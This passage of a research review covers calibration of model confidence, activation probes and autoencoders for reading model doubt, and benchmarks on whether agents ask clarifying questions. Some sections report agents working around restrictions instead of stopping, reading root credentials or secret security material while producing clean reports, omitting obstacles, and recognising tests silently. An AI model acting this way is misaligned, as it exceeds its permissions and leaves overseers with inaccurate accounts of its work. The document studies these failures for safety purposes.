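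Even an accurate confidence report also doesn't show why the system is uncertain. Damani and colleagues note that their reward doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The analysis by Kalai and colleagues has a related limit, because it doesn't cover cases where the prompt and response alone can't show whether the response is an error, such as when a user asks about "phones" but means landlines.

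Some methods calibrate confidence without needing correct answers. *BaseCal* (2026) recalibrates a tuned model using signals from its base model, which post-training hasn't made overconfident. This may not work for models that reason at length. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that for five Qwen3 models, confidence taken from the base model did worse than checking whether repeated answers agreed. Neither signal would help in the tank example. The base model wasn't trained on the user's feedback, so its confidence can't show what that feedback left out. A classifier that sorts by brightness will give the same wrong answer every time, so checking for agreement won't reveal the error.

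A person could label a random sample of new cases and score the model's confidence on those. This would eventually supply the missing information, but rare gaps would have little influence on training. Suppose one sampled picture in 1,000 shows an American tank in sunshine, and the model calls each one Soviet with 99% confidence. Its Brier penalty on each of these pictures is 0.98, but together they add only about 0.001 to its average penalty. Misstating its confidence by three percentage points on every picture would add about as much. Training may therefore correct that small error long before it corrects the more serious one about American tanks.

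### Reading doubt from internal activity

Since training shapes what a model says, some researchers look for doubt in its activations instead, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers have the model answer questions with known answers and record an activation vector φ for each one. They then fit a list of weights θ so that

1 / (1 + e^(−θᵀφ))

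predicts the chance that the answer is right. The reward for answering never acts on the probe's output, so the model has no direct incentive to make it look confident. Damani and colleagues also cite evidence that activations contain information about errors that doesn't show in the output.

Damani and colleagues' own probe transferred badly. After training on math, its discrimination was 65% on math problems but only 53% on other tasks. Discrimination fell from 78% to 55% for the separate classifier, a whole language model trained to predict errors, and from 67% to 60% for RLCR. They tested only one kind of probe, on the final layer of a small model, so better probes may exist. But any probe trained this way needs known answers, and it can learn signs of difficulty that are specific to its training questions. It also can't detect information that the activations don't represent, which is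 probably why the CoinRun helper with access to the agent's internal features failed to ask about the coin.

Other tools don't need labeled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

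A tool like this could be useful for underdetermined behavior even if the model has no uncertainty to report. If the descriptions for tank pictures kept mentioning sunlight and never the tank, an engineer would have reason to suspect that the model had learned the brightness rule. On a benchmark where AI agents try to find what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than those using the baseline methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. However, the tool's training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a plausible description may be wrong.

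Models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor models by inspecting their activations directly.

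### Can a model describe its own training?

Models can describe some of what training has taught them. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of risky choices that never called them risky. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. This suggests a model trained on the tank pictures might be able to report that it sorts by brightness. A person who read that report would know the rule was wrong, even if the model hadn't detected that the training pictures also fit another rule.

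Reporting a gap is harder, because the model would have to describe feedback it never received. Research on introspection mostly concerns what happens inside a model as it runs. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) is about awareness of internal states, and Anthropic describes *Activation Oracles* (2025) as training language models to answer questions about their own activations. A model could be good at both and still be unable to identify the comparisons its raters never made.

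A direct test would have to rule out lucky guesses, since a model trained on text about machine learning could correctly report that its preference data confuses length with quality just because such data often does. Researchers could make ten copies of a model, remove a different kind of comparison from each copy's training data, and ask each copy to pick its gap from the same list of ten. Copies that relied only on general knowledge would tend to pick the same item, so about 10% of them would be right. If the copies did much better than that, the researchers could check whether the ability survived further training that scored answers only as right or wrong.

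## Do agents stop and ask during long tasks?

Most tests of stated confidence score one answer at a time. An agent that edits code or books travel makes many decisions in a row, and it may not discover what a request left out until partway through the task. For example, "Delete the old reports" seems clear until the agent finds two folders of them, one of which another team still uses.

Occasional oversights add up over a long task. If a task contains ten underspecified decisions and the agent notices each one 90% of the time, independently, it will notice all ten only about 35% of the time. To notice all ten in 90% of tasks, it would have to notice each one about 99% of the time. An agent that overlooks one kind of underspecified decision will probably overlook it every time, so some tasks will go better than these estimates and others much worse.

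The harm from a mistake also changes during the task, so no single confidence threshold suits every decision. Suppose asking a question is as bad as redoing 10 steps. A wrong assumption at step 10 of 100 can spoil 90 steps, so by Chow's rule the agent should ask when its chance of error is above 11%. The same mistake at step 95 can spoil only 5 steps, so the agent should carry on. But if step 95 deletes the only copy of a folder, and losing it is as bad as redoing 500 steps, the agent should ask when its chance of error is above 2%.

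Mistakes can also spread between agents. Lin and colleagues, who built AgentAsk, describe how a unit or condition missing from one agent's message is replaced by a wrong default that later agents build on.

### KnowNo's guarantee for whole tasks

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), by Allen Ren, Anushri Dixit and colleagues, describes KnowNo, an early attempt to guarantee that a robot would ask when it needed to. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. KnowNo then uses conformal prediction to set a cut-off from example tasks with known answers, and keeps every action above it. The robot acts if one action remains and asks if several do. With a cut-off of 20%, for example, it would ask if the plastic bowl had a probability of 55% and the metal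 one 40%.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks, because a separate guarantee for each step would still allow errors in many long tasks. They score each example task by the lowest probability the model gave to the correct action at any step. At a 95% level, the remaining actions include the correct one at every step in at least 95% of tasks.

The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the examples and that the person answers correctly. Coding agents would have trouble meeting the first assumption, because users keep bringing them new projects. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, so the robot may still drop the bowl. It also doesn't limit the number of questions, so a model that knows very little can satisfy it by asking at nearly every step.

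### Software tasks with details removed

Coding agents now do very well when instructions are complete. According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose from 79.2% in December 2025 to 97% in September 2026. But such benchmarks assume that the task description is sound.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the same 500 issues, which removed mostly code snippets and error messages. GPT-4o also played the user, answering questions only with information from the full issue. Unless explicitly encouraged to ask questions, the models almost never did.

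The team gave models a mix of complete and shortened issues and let them ask questions, to test whether they could tell the two kinds apart. The prompts ranged from permission to ask if anything was unclear to a statement that questions were critical to success.

| Model | Prompt | Asked about shortened issues | Asked about complete issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May ask | 56% | 8% |
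| Claude Sonnet 4 | Questions are critical | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Check that nothing is missing | 91% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Check that nothing is missing | 91% | 95% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any of the three | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows that Llama asked about nearly everything, so its 91% doesn't mean it could tell the two kinds of issue apart. Only the Claude Sonnet models distinguished them well, and how well depended on the prompt. The test was also fairly easy, because real underspecified issues tend to contain more technical detail than the shortened ones. It counted only questions in the first three turns, so it didn't measure whether the models notice gaps that appear later.

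In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask, and all of them solved significantly more of the shortened issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete issues, while Llama reached 54% of its own. But Claude Sonnet 4 took more steps when it asked, averaging 75 compared with 65 when it didn't.

The models also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 usually explored the code first and then asked around four questions, mostly for information it couldn't find in the code. Qwen asked around six, and when the user told it which files to change, it often searched for them again.

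These models are now old. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on office work, coding and tasks with many software tools. It removed details from a task, then ran agents on it to see whether the details mattered. A missing detail was critical if agents always failed without it, and harmless if they reliably worked it out. Agents were right not to ask about harmless ones.

Pu and colleagues gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. Usage ranged from 0% for Gemini 3 Flash on coding to 97% for GPT-5.2 on the tool tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the tool tasks at least once in three attempts when it couldn't ask questions, 78% when it could, and all of them when it had complete instructions.

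Pu and colleagues also found that vague instructions could be harder for agents to handle than instructions with details deleted. An agent that reads "the file" may confidently pick one, but it may notice that something is missing if the instructions don't mention a file.

### Gaps that don't stop the work

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared missing details that make a task impossible to finish with those that only make it possible to finish the task in the wrong way. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the restrictions were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with tools and manage its work, for 20,160 runs in total.

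To succeed, an agent had to finish the task and keep to the original restrictions, which were checked separately. On complete tasks, agents finished 77.0% of the time and succeeded 76.5% of the time.

| What was unclear | Asked | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
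| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions, ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Restrictions, missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents asked least when their instructions left out restrictions. An agent without a goal soon gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but a missing restriction doesn't stop it from working. Agents with missing restrictions therefore finished as often as those with complete instructions, but every run that finished broke a restriction.

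The zero is partly due to the test, which judged agents by rules they hadn't been told. Some rules were easy to guess. In one task, agents setting up a storage bucket read the account's root credentials, which a careful person would probably have left alone or asked about. But an agent isn't much at fault for failing to ask about a rule that nobody could guess.

An agent's finished work may not show what it did during the task. In a task about access logs, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced identical reports in all 12 runs that the researchers compared. In some of those runs it had also read secret security material, which a person checking only the report would not have noticed.

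Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study. For the last column, whenever an agent asked, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the agent's average result on the complete task. This is optimistic because it assumes that the user supplies everything missing. Even so, success with missing restrictions rises only to 3.2%, because so few agents asked.

An unfinished task doesn't show that the agent noticed a missing goal, either. In 112 runs with missing goals, one combination of model and harness left the task unfinished without breaking any restrictions. It asked for clarification in 55 of those runs.

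How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Across the six incomplete versions, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses, which used the same five models. How often a model asks in one product may therefore be a poor predictor of how often it asks in another.

### Pauses and workarounds in practice

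Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how often Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops and why. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it.

Only 13% of Claude's pauses were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. Claude itself sorted the pauses into these categories.

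Anthropic takes Claude's more frequent questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The records also can't show how often Claude should have asked but didn't.

Anthropic published less reassuring evidence in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. These cases show that an agent can fail to stop even when it runs into an obstacle directly. They don't show how often Claude stops at a restriction, because they were all cases in which something had gone wrong.

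An agent can also get stuck without saying so. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page titled "Blocker Deception", but an omission alone doesn't show that a model meant to deceive.

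When an agent doesn't mention an obstacle, it can be worse for the user than when it doesn't ask a question, because the work may look complete. The effect of the extra instructions is consistent with *Ambig-SWE*, which found that the wording of the prompt strongly affected whether some models asked.

### What developers want models to do

Under OpenAI's first Model Spec, its 2024 description of how its models should behave, a model talking with a person should ask for clarification when a request was noticeably unclear, but by default should not ask when its output went to a program. The October 2026 version relies more on judgment, because OpenAI reasons that more capable models need it in situations their instructions don't cover. This version is founded on faithfulness to human intent and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value.

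Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses long tasks more directly. It says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, and suggests that Claude find a way to ask while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay, it says, just before a destructive action. If Claude can't do a task as specified, Anthropic would much rather it report this than get around a safeguard. The workarounds in October went against that guidance.

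Both companies rely on the model to recognize such moments, and agents do this worst when the instructions leave out a restriction. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state first which operations and data are allowed. They also advise harness developers to let agents ask about an unresolved requirement before taking any action that depends on it.

### The case against frequent questions

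Agents that ask too rarely could be encouraged to ask more, but later questions tend to be worth less than earlier ones. Pu and colleagues varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about how busy the user was, and measured how much its questions improved its average progress on the tool tasks.

| What the agent was told about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in average progress |
|---|---|---|
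| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

The 124 questions to the very busy user gained about 0.13 points each. Each extra question gained 0.11 points between 124 and 186 questions, but only 0.03 between 186 and 266. GPT-5.2 asked about two and a half times as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these tasks, but the share of tasks solved rose by 32 points for both models.

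Pu and colleagues say that asking a question breaks the person's concentration, delays the work, and can erode trust in the agent. They didn't measure any of these effects, and tests with a simulated user wouldn't capture a real person's fatigue.

Frequent questions can also make each one less useful as a safeguard, because people start approving by habit. Suppose two agents each make two decisions a day that would do serious damage. The first agent asks 10 questions a day, including one about a damaging decision. Its user reads 90% of its questions carefully, and so catches 0.9 damaging decisions a day on average. The second agent recognizes more of its doubts and asks 100 questions a day, including one about each damaging decision. But its user reads only 40% of its questions carefully and catches 0.8 damaging decisions a day on average, so the second agent is slightly less safe.

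There is some evidence that people tire of approving actions. Newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are watching the work and stepping in when needed, and argues that requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. However, an interruption only helps if the person sees the problem in time, and the access-log reports show that some problems leave no visible trace.

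Approving an action takes one click, so people can easily start doing it out of habit. A question such as "Which of these two folders should I delete?" is harder to answer without reading it. Developers could also save questions for decisions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface appear irreversible, so asking before each one would mean about eight questions per 1,000 actions. The share varies widely between agents, and one that emails customers takes such actions constantly.

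Training can also reduce the burden. M R and colleagues trained their image assistant with simulated users who could run out of patience. In their study with real people, the trained assistant reduced the total time people spent. But a request for an image is much shorter than a long coding task, and mistakes in an image are easy to see.

### Finding the right rate

Developers can't determine how often agents should ask questions just from records of the questions they do ask, because the most important cases may be those in which an agent carried on without asking. A developer could show users a random sample of these cases afterward and ask whether they would have wanted a question. If the agent's assumption was seriously wrong in one of every 200 cases, reviewing about 600 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one such error.

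The developer could then give different groups of users agents that differ only in how readily they ask. Each user should keep the same version for several weeks, since habits take time to form. The developer would record how long users took to answer and get back to their own work, how often an answer changed what the agent did, and how much work had to be redone. CLEAT compares asking with carrying on in simulation, and this experiment would extend that comparison to real people.

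To measure how often users approve requests out of habit, the developer could occasionally have the agent ask permission to do something clearly wrong. Users would consent to these tests in advance, and the action would be disabled. If users approved more of these requests from the agent that asked most often, some of its questions would be harmful.

The results should be reported separately for reversible and irreversible actions and for different kinds of work. Software changes are unusually easy to test and undo, so a rate of asking that suits coding could be far too low for medicine or finance. If asking more questions took more time than it saved in redone work, and didn't make serious mistakes rarer, the agent would already be asking enough.
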